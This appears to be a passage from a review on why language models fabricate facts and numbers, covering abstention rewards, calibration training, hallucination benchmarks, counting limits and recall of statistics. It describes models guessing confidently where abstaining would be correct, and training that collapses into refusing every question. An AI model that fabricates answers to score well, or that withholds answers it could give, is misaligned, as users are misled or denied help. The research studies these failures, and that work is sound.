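For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of stating the scoring rule in the prompt, using SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first scored ordinary answers with a penalty of 1, so a model's score was its share of correct answers minus its share of wrong ones. Then they stated the rule in the prompt, in an equivalent form that gave half a point for abstaining. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had smaller gains.

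None of the models had any further training, so some of their guessing was a default that an instruction could change. But even with the instruction, they still guessed too often at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce fabrication. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the results with no stated penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

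| Model | Correct without the check | Correct with it | Wrong without the check | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two to four wrong answers for every correct answer it lost. For all four models, a developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it, while one who subtracted a point for each error would adopt it. The experiment makes the incentive clear, but it doesn't show how often developers have turned down such methods.

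### Rewarding accurate confidence

A stronger test of the explanation is to change the reward during training. Damani and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence, q, along with each answer, and used the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure in weather forecasting and other kinds of prediction. It is smallest on average when the stated confidence matches the real chance of success.

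Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. Its expected reward is 0.36 if it states a confidence of 60%, 0.20 if it states 100%, and zero if it states 0%. When the stated confidence matches the probability p that the answer is right, the expected reward is p². This rises with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some measures of calibration lack this property. If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and an honestly stated confidence of 50% would have an expected reward of about −0.19. The model could get a higher reward, zero, by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

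The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions with background paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed at least one paragraph needed for the answer. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets, including SimpleQA. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, so zero is ideal.

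| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

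The new reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had a calibration error almost exactly equal to its share of wrong answers, as would happen if its stated confidence were nearly 100% for every answer.

However, the base model was badly overconfident before any reinforcement learning. On the other datasets, the right-or-wrong reward raised its calibration error only from 0.40 to 0.46. The experiment is therefore evidence that a different reward can reduce overconfidence, but it is weaker evidence that the usual reward causes most of it.

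With better calibration, the model still attempted every question, and about 44% of its answers on the other datasets were wrong.

### Rewarding abstention, and how it can fail

Other researchers reward abstention directly. A common scheme, which *KARL* (2026) attributes to Wei and colleagues (2025), gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This should in theory teach a model to answer when it is more than 50% confident, but in practice a model can learn to abstain on everything.

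The failure comes from a popular training method, GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model tries a hard question eight times, giving seven wrong answers and one abstention. The average reward is −0.875, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. A milder penalty for wrong answers wouldn't help, because GRPO divides each response's difference from the average by the spread of rewards in the group. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the push towards abstaining is therefore equally strong whatever the penalty.

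Once the model abstains all eight times, every response gets the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. This can happen early in training, before the model has learned to answer questions within its reach. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) adds that the collapse can disable a common safeguard, a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

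One solution is to make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success. If the chance is 80%, abstaining earns 0.2, while answering earns 0.8 on average. If it is 20%, abstaining earns 0.8, while answering earns 0.2 on average. The method also lowers the reward for abstaining when training shows signs of collapse.

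Another approach lets the user decide how cautious the model should be. *TIAR* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the user specify a risk level t between 0 and 1 and sets the reward for abstaining at 2t − 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and an error −1, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the answer is correct, so the model should answer only when p is above t. This builds the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues into training.

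*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models with different sizes of reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward controlled how much accuracy the models lost.

### A benchmark that subtracts errors

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes the best-known benchmark of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Models have no access to search, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The main score is

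net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. The benchmark also reports

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the share of its answers that are false. GPT-5, for example, was correct on 39% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

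In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later led with 33, and GPT-6 Astra with 44. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a score of 67 for Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting.

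| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original | 54% | 40% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | At most 66% | At most 4% | 4% |

Several of these figures are calculated from published ones. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro Preview comes from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The limit for Gemini 4 Argon follows from its hallucination rate and its absence from the top three net scores, the lowest of which was 64.

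Claude Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus did, mainly because it knows more. When it doesn't produce the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro did so 88% of the time, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so greater knowledge had not made it more cautious. The rate then fell to 4% in Gemini 4, and the change of questions is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Google must have made the model much more willing to abstain, although we can't tell from the scores alone whether it did so by changing the rewards.

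OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI's own figures are much lower. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% in an early version of the launch announcement to 2% around the time of publication, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. These percentages aren't comparable with those from Artificial Analysis, which uses unusually hard questions and leaves correct answers out of the denominator.

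A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. A model that small can achieve that rate only by abstaining on nearly everything it doesn't know.

Artificial Analysis has also added these results to its overall ranking of models, the sort of change that Kalai and colleagues called for. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 1, a weight of 5%. With these weights, an extra correct answer can lower a model's overall score. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 incorrectly, and abstains on nine. The two parts contribute 10.04 points to its overall score. If it had correctly answered one of the questions it abstained on, its hallucination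 rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, and the contribution would fall to 10.00. The net score avoids this problem because an extra correct answer always raises it.

### What users lose and what they want

The main drawback of abstention is that a model withholds some correct answers. In the experiment with repeated answers, Grok 4 lost 13 percentage points of accuracy, which could matter a great deal to someone who can easily check an answer and would rather have a good guess than nothing. A threshold near zero suits that person, and an open rubric allows it.

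The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. The threshold can also change how models rank. With a penalty of 1, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. With a penalty of 3, it would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. A model that answered 60% of the questions correctly and 2% incorrectly would rank below Fable with a penalty of 1, scoring 58, but above it with a penalty of 3, scoring 54.

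Users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that handles stated penalties well may still have to infer from the conversation how much a mistake would matter. Tests that leave the penalty unstated could measure that ability, but the designers would have to agree on how harmful each error is.

Many users may also prefer an assistant that sounds confident. If the people who compare responses during post-training favour confident answers, training on their choices will reward guessing even if every benchmark penalises it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a wrong answer below no answer, but raters can't apply that ranking if they can't tell that an answer is wrong. So new benchmarks would not be enough unless developers also had raters check the facts.

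A model could instead give its best guess with a warning, so users would still get the useful answers. Kalai and colleagues note that exact probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". They also point out that some people ignore warnings, in which case withholding the answer may be safer.

### Why incentives are not enough

Penalizing wrong answers can teach a model to answer only when it is confident, but this helps only if its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose two models would each get the same 40 of 100 questions right, and they gain a point for each right answer, lose a point for each wrong one and score zero for abstaining. If the first model could tell exactly which of its answers were right, it would give only those and score 40. If the second couldn't tell at all, its confidence would be 40% on every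 question, so it would do best to abstain throughout and score zero.

Training can improve this ability somewhat. Damani and colleagues measured how often a model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On the six other datasets, the figure was 50% after training with the right-or-wrong reward and 68% after training with the reward that included confidence. The second model still failed to give the correct answer higher confidence in nearly a third of comparisons, and no confidence threshold could have prevented the resulting mistakes.

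## The view that models lack a dependable way to handle exact numbers

Missing facts and failed recall are problems of memory, but some numerical errors occur even when the prompt contains everything needed to answer the question. On this view, models make these errors because they have no reliable procedure for counting or producing exact digits, so they give a number that is merely likely.

### Letters inside tokens

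DeepSeek-V3's wrong counts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" show how tokens can hide letters. The network receives each of the word's four tokens, D/EEP/SEE/K, as a vocabulary entry with no information about its spelling. The only D is a token of its own, but to count correctly the model must still have learned that the other three tokens contain no Ds. Spelling the word out, as DeepSeek-R1 does in its reasoning, makes each letter a separate token that the model can check individually.

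Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of error to a poor model rather than to arbitrary facts, because spelling follows a pattern that a model could learn. They give the example of a model that predicts each word from only the two before it. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", although the first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. They infer that DeepSeek-V3 has a similar weakness, because R1 counts letters reliably and probably learned from similar data.

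### How far models can count

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the items in sequences such as "a, a, a, a". Spelling is not an issue in this task because the items are identical letters separated by commas. The models had no tools and were told to return a single whole number. The researchers started with one item, lengthened the sequence step by step, and marked an answer right only if it was exact.

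The first wrong answer is a poor guide to a model's limit. The researchers ran 296 tests, since many models took the test both with and without reasoning, and in 284 of them the model correctly counted some longer sequence after its first mistake. Dai and Fan therefore define counting capacity as the length up to which a model returns the exact count more often than not. To find it, they look for the cut-off that best divides the results into a part where the model is right more than half the time and a part where it is right less than half the time. For a cut-off after k of n lengths, with c₁ right answers before it and c₂ after it,

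log-likelihood = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of right answers before and after the cut-off. The best cut-off has the highest log-likelihood. It counts as a real limit only if it beats a single success rate for all the results by more than ln n.

Suppose a model answers correctly at 48 of the first 50 lengths and 5 of the next 50. A cut-off at 50 has a log-likelihood of −24.7, compared with −69.1 for a single rate of 53%. The improvement of 44.5 is far above ln 100, which is 4.6, so the model has a capacity of 50 unless another cut-off fits better.

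The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, although the test could have gone up to 3,000. Accuracy fell abruptly. GPT-5.4 was right at least 80% of the time at 205 items, but no more than 20% at 216.

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
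| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 | At least 72 |

Newer models are not always better at counting. Claude Opus 4.6 could count more than 600 items, but Claude Opus 5 lost count before 200. The median counting capacity rose from 35 for the four 2023 models to 56 for the 2026 models, while the amount of text a typical model can take in grew about 80-fold. Smaller differences in the table may mean nothing, because two tests of the same model sometimes differed by 20% to 30%, which is about the gap between Opus 5's two scores.

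How high a model can count also depends on the symbols used. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Even so, models that did well with one set of symbols tended to do well with the others. Across 16 models and 11 sets of symbols, differences between models explained 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and the symbols explained 6%.

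### Wrong counts at round numbers

Past their capacity, models often gave a round number regardless of the true count, and in other cases they were off by a round amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors past this point, and the last digit of its answers was usually right. When Dai and Fan asked for the number in words, 31 of 62 errors were still exactly 100 too low. The error therefore doesn't arise when the model writes the digits of its answer, although it may arise earlier, in its reasoning.

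A model's answers vary between attempts near its limit. Dai and Fan retested ten models five times each around the point where they began to fail, and found that right and wrong answers at a given length were about as mixed as independent random draws. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model run at temperature zero, had the most variable limit, ranging from 370 to 424.

Over a whole test, however, a model's mistakes form a recognizable pattern. One reseller advertised six Claude models under ten names. Dai and Fan tested eight of the names and got almost the same answers from all of them, including the same mistakes. The reseller later confirmed that all eight were the same model.

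### Why reasoning helps with letters but not with identical items

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero. Seven models gained more than half their original capacity, including several DeepSeek models that could count only 10 to 15 items without reasoning, and two lost more than a third. In 16 of the tests with reasoning, the model ran out of tokens before its limit was clear, but quadrupling the token allowance raised the median change by only one item.

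The researchers argue that identical items are hard to count because nothing marks each one's position. When a model spells out "DEEPSEEK", it can match each letter to a place in the word. In a sequence of 200 identical letters, its count may reach 93, but nothing distinguishes the 93rd letter from the 92nd or 94th. It can write a numbered list, "1: a, 2: a", but it is then counting the items in its own list, with no reliable sign of when to stop.

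The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In 125 of the 697 pieces of reasoning that led to wrong answers, the model stopped counting at a round number, and in 96 it counted past the true end. One model counted to 1,000, then wrote that this had been a simulation and that it still had to count the actual sequence. In 434 cases, the final answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning.

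Models can carry out long tasks when the steps are distinguishable, so length is not the main obstacle. Dai and Fan gave Claude Sonnet 5 a shuffled list of links, each stating that one word points to another, and asked it to follow the chain to the end. It could follow about 300 links but could count only 89 identical items. It also kept a correct running total through 320 additions and subtractions. However, "DEEPSEEK" has only eight letters, and some of the contrast with long sequences comes from that shortness.

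### Lists of different items

Most lists that people want to count contain different items, which offer landmarks. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models lists of 3 to 15 items to count. When the items were common English words, accuracy ranged from 30% for OLMo 2 32B to 86% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

The models made different mistakes with the same lists. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of 10 common words but only 5% of lists of 11, which it tended to count as 12. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low, while OLMo's clustered around a few mid-range numbers. A general difficulty with longer lists would not produce such different patterns.

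The number of tokens doesn't explain the errors either. Lists of random strings used about four times as many tokens as lists of common words, yet all seven models counted the strings more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The strings look less alike than the words do, which may have made them easier to track.

When Ait Hou and colleagues had three of the models write out the items before giving the total, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%. This fits the landmark explanation, because a model can match each word it writes to a word in the prompt. However, training a model to reason does not guarantee that it will count this way. A version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still miscounted more than half of the common-word lists when asked only for the total.

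The kind of item on a list can also affect accuracy. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (January 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka tested four models on lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, personal names, phone numbers and symbols. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst category was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. Each category had only 80 lists, so a model equally accurate on all six could still show an average gap of up to about 14 points by chance. The results are therefore convincing only for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

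The gaps for o3 and Claude barely changed when the researchers named the symbol separating the items or put a tag around each item, so unclear boundaries between items don't explain the failures. More reasoning didn't noticeably improve o3's accuracy. As in the tests with identical letters, the wrong answers were often round numbers. More than half of each model's errors were multiples of ten.

### Correct counts inside models that answer wrongly

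A model can give the wrong count even when the right one can be recovered from its internal state, the list of numbers it calculates for each token. Researchers look for the count with a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. They choose the weights so that the total matches the true count for some prompts, then test the probe on others.

When the models tested by Ait Hou and colleagues gave a wrong answer, a probe found the right one 85% to 96% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled counts were right only about 7% of the time. *RepProbe* (2026) reports a similar result for models that count repeated actions in videos. The right count was readable in the model's final internal state, but its answers tended to be one of a few preferred numbers.

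Researchers disagree about what goes wrong between the internal count and the answer. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, attributes the error to a block of the network near the output, which replaces the correct count with a fixed wrong number. When asked to count ten repetitions of "apple", Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 on every run. The correct answer ranked first until a late block replaced it with 14. The evidence is less clear for Llama 3.2 1B, which always answered 8, because the leading answer was already wrong before the block changed it from 12 to 8.

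Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, instead proposes a mismatch between how a model encodes a count and how it chooses which digit to output. The output layer scores each digit by applying that digit's own set of weights to the model's final internal state. Garcia found that the pattern of numbers encoding the count is almost unrelated to these weights, with a similarity of at most 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the count has little effect on which digit the model picks.

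To test this, Garcia retrained only the output weights for nine digits in Qwen3 8B. The model then chose the right digit 61% of the time when restricted to digits, but it never produced the right answer when writing freely. Retraining a small part of the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, raised free-writing accuracy on counting questions from 7% to between 95% and 97%, and a version trained on several tasks averaged 83%. This suggests that many of the errors occur because the count doesn't reach the position where the model writes its answer, although the training may also have taught the model to count better.

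Ait Hou and colleagues doubt that a single cause explains the errors in all models. They partly reversed the output of a late block, which corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models. The same change corrected only about 5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of error. In one test on a Qwen model, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

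Even if a probe can read a count, the model may not use it. In a sequence of identical items, a higher count always means a longer prompt, so a probe could be measuring length instead. Dai and Fan mixed the items to be counted with others and could still read the count separately from the length. But once a sequence was longer than a model's capacity, no probe recovered the exact count, only a rough signal of its size. For long sequences, the problem therefore goes beyond reporting a count that the model already has.

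### A preference for small digits

Models can also favour particular digits. In many real-world collections of numbers, such as populations and prices, small first digits are more common than large ones, a pattern known as Benford's law. The share of numbers that begin with the digit d is roughly

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. One reason is that a town of 1,000 people has to double in size before its population starts with a 2, while a town of 9,000 has to grow by only a ninth to reach 10,000.

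Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew towards small digits in a 22-terabyte collection of training text. They then gave six open models arithmetic and algebra problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models overused small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of all digits instead of the expected 10%. The skew was stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer, which suggests that models fall back on common digits when they are uncertain. The researchers could measure this only in models that write one digit per token, which excluded models such as Llama 3.1 that have multi-digit tokens.

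The bias can affect very simple tasks. When asked to double the last number in a sequence ending "2.95, 1.81, 8.26", Llama 3.1 8B treated 1.81 as the last number. It was much more accurate when the last number contained small digits.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the bias to particular neurons, the small units that make up the network. They disabled the 0.01% that most strongly favoured the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits. Across four models and four kinds of problem, this corrected between 0.2% and 5% of all answers, but overall accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. When Qwen 2.5 7B calculated roots to the nearest whole number, the change corrected 5.0% of answers and made 5.8% wrong. The experiment shows that these neurons affect some errors, but not that removing the bias would make a model better at arithmetic.

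The four models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. The researchers don't claim to have proved that the training text causes the bias, which would require training models on text with different digits. A preference for small digits also doesn't explain most of the counting errors, such as Llama 3.2 1B answering 8 for ten items or Gemini 3.7 Flash undercounting by exactly 100.

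### When a program does the counting

A short program avoids these problems. In Python, `"DEEPSEEK".count("D")` always returns 1, and a program can count a million identical items as reliably as ten. The weakness therefore matters most when a model answers unaided, as the models did in nearly all these tests. It can also matter in software that uses tools if the model has to state a number itself. When Ait Hou and colleagues told two models to give the number of items they would pass to a tool, both still made their usual errors on odd-length lists.

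A program can also count only what it receives. Dai and Fan had two models copy a sequence into a tool, and both began to make mistakes at a few hundred items. Gemini 3.7 Flash left out blocks of 50 to 200 items, while Claude Sonnet 5 added extra ones. A program that reads the original text avoids this problem. When Ríos-García and colleagues gave models a Python tool, accuracy rose, but the gap between the easiest and hardest categories widened. A counting program also can't supply a number that isn't in the prompt. The model has to remember a birthday, for example, and may have to estimate the number of dentists in a city.

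## Do remembered and estimated quantities fail like other facts?

Models get quantities wrong for many of the same reasons they get names and places wrong, especially when the fact is rare. Numbers also have problems of their own. Two reliable sources can publish different figures for the same thing, and a model can blend two figures into a third that nobody published.

### Questions with more than one right number

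A person who asks "How many languages are spoken in Indonesia?" might be told 700, 750 or 27. *Answering Count Questions with Structured Answers from Text* (Ghosh, Razniewski and Weikum, 2022) uses this question to show how honest answers can differ. The paper's system, which predates today's chat assistants, finds numbers in text passages and picks a main one, in this case an estimated 700 languages. It treats "about 750 dialects" as another way of counting the same thing, because the number is close and the meaning is similar. It classifies "27 major regional languages" as a subgroup and "85 million native speakers" as a count of something else.

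Numbers have to be grouped by what they count before they are combined. The average of 700 and 27 is about 364, which is not the answer to either question. Even when all the numbers count the same thing, the result depends on the rule for combining them. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, five passages give 150, 160, 180, 180 and 210. The most frequent number is 180, the system is most confident in 150, and the median weighted by confidence is 160.

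When a model's answers differ because a question is ambiguous, a user can check the explanation. If the model answers 700 on one attempt and 27 on another, the user can ask what each number counts, for which year, and according to which source. The user then has to look up the sources, because the model could fabricate them. The two answers are compatible if they use different definitions and a real source supports each. If the model gives 700 and 640 for the same definition, year and source, at least one is wrong. A model that answers 700 every time is consistent, but its answer doesn't show that the question was ambiguous.

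Even a precisely defined statistic can have different published values. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of facts about Nigeria with an extension to 54 countries, notes that the World Bank's database and national health surveys give different fertility rates, so it ties each statistic to a single source. A test that does this will mark a model wrong for correctly recalling the other source's figure, so some measured errors reflect disagreement between sources.

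### Dates and quantities compared with names and places

Early evidence suggested that models were worse at numbers than at names. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested 31 models on simple questions whose answers were entities (such as people, places and organisations), dates or numbers. The best model, GPT-4, answered 65.9% correctly after seeing ten examples. The GPT and Llama models with results broken down by answer type did worse on dates and numbers than on entities.

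*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a different order for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, tested on facts from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia.

| Type of fact | Wrong | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% | 63.4% | 2.4% |
| Relations between people or organisations | 31.7% | 65.8% | 2.5% |
| Quantities | 16.5% | 80.9% | 2.6% |
| Places | 12.8% | 84.8% | 2.4% |

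Both studies found dates hard, but their results differ on quantities, which GPT-4o got right more often than relations. One reason may be how the researchers grouped the questions. Yuan and colleagues grouped people and places as entities, and questions about countries were among the easiest. Shen and colleagues separated the two, and their results show that places are much easier than people. Scoring may also matter, because Yuan and colleagues accepted alternative names for an entity but gave no credit for a number that was nearly right. They also took half their questions from the least-read quarter of Wikipedia subjects.

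The differences between kinds of quantity may be larger than the difference between quantities and names. Yuan and colleagues tested both atomic numbers, which follow a fixed table, and the number of children a person had, which is arbitrary. Many of GPT-4o's errors also look like confusion between stored facts rather than random numbers. Shen and colleagues classified 34% of its wrong answers as mix-ups between similar entities and 28% as swapped dates, such as a death date given as a birth date. Another 24% were wrong values with the right units.

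Unlike names, quantities can be zero, which causes errors because people seldom write down what a thing lacks. In *Can Large Language Models put 2 and 2 together?*, Panas, Seth and Belle (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how many legs, wheels, fins and other parts various things have. Both models struggled when the answer was zero. When asked about parts that a unicycle, bicycle or tricycle doesn't have, GPT-3.5 tended to answer 1, 2 and 3 respectively. These models are old, but Panas and colleagues blame the scarcity of text about missing parts, and such text is still scarce.

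### Statistics about poorer countries

WorldBench (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tests whether models can recall World Bank statistics for individual countries. *BRoverbs* (2025), a paper on Portuguese proverbs that reviews earlier tests, reports that models made notably more errors about lower-income countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa.

The gap extends beyond numbers. *ListQA* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers are lists of facts, and every family and size of model did worst on material about Africa and Asia. Because 78% of the questions concerned North America, the overall scores barely reflected this weakness. In the test by Shen and colleagues, which mixed all four types of fact, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 22% for the best-documented group of languages to 44% for the least-documented.

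These results fit the view that models fail on facts that appear rarely in their training data. For statistics, the test may also account for part of the gap in accuracy between richer and poorer countries. If official sources disagree more about poorer countries, as they do about fertility rates, a test that checks answers against only one source will exaggerate the gap.

### What a model remembers of economic history

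The most detailed study of recalled statistics comes from the US Federal Reserve. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model without web access, for quarterly US economic figures going back to the 1940s. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points, a measure of typical error that gives large misses more weight.

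| Decade | Unemployment rate | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model recalled recent unemployment almost exactly but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP and industrial production. Crane and colleagues warn that the economy was more volatile in earlier decades, so the model's larger errors for those decades don't necessarily mean that the training data contain less about them. A model that remembered only the general level of growth around a given year would make larger errors in a volatile decade, even if it remembered every decade equally well. The same caution applies to comparisons between indicators, since unemployment changes slowly and a rough memory of the year gets each quarter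 nearly right.

Statistical agencies publish an early figure for GDP growth and later revise it, so each quarter has at least two correct numbers. Crane and colleagues asked for the first and revised figures separately and checked which published figures best matched the LLM answers for 1980 to 2019. When they asked for the revised figure, the best match was a mixture of 59% revised and 41% first. When they asked for the first figure, the best mixture was 66% first and 34% revised. If the first figure was 2.0% and the revised one 3.0%, those mixtures would give about 2.6% and 2.3%, neither of which was published.

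Blending two right answers into a wrong one would be a failure specific to quantities, since names can't be averaged. The evidence for it is indirect, because each estimate was an average of ten answers and the weights summarise 160 quarters. A model that sometimes recalled the first figure and sometimes the revised one would produce similar weights without blending them in any single answer.

The researchers also tested whether figures from neighbouring quarters affect the model's answers. They told the model to ignore anything after the quarter in question, then checked whether its answer was higher when growth in the next quarter beat professional forecasts. After controlling for actual and expected growth, they found that each percentage point by which the next quarter beat forecasts was associated with an answer 0.27 points higher for 1960–1989 and 0.16 points higher for 1990–2024, excluding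 2020. The effect disappeared when they combined all the years or left out the controls, and they call the evidence preliminary.

The confusion over release dates is clearer. For each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked the model which month's data had most recently come out for 13 economic indicators. The model was usually right or only a few days off. In January 2015 it placed the monthly jobs report on the 2nd, apparently because the report usually comes out on the first Friday, but that month it came out on the 9th. Small errors like this add up across indicators. On 20% of days, most of the model's answers treated at least one unpublished report as already out, although no single indicator had this problem on more than 7%.

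Exact recall can also be misleading, because a model may appear to forecast a number that it remembers. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models reproduced exact economic and financial values from before the end of their training data, even when told to respect a historical cut-off. Their models recalled values more accurately than the Federal Reserve's models did, which Crane and colleagues attributed to differences in model or prompt. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, ruled out recall by asking ChatGPT to forecast US inflation before the figures existed. These forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date, although ChatGPT's "forecasts" of past inflation had been about as good as those from standard methods.

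### Better estimates inside the model than in its answers

A model may have information about a statistic that it does not use in its answer. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, gave small open models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They compared the models' completions with estimates from a linear probe, the same kind of tool that researchers have used to read item counts from a model's internal state. They trained the probe on the true figures for counties in some US states and tested it on counties in others.

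For common statistics such as population and unemployment, the written answers were at least as good as the probe's estimates. Llama 3 8B reproduced the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. For less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the probe did substantially better. The written answers clustered around a few values, while the probe's estimates were spread out more like the real figures. A few dozen known values were usually enough to train the probe.

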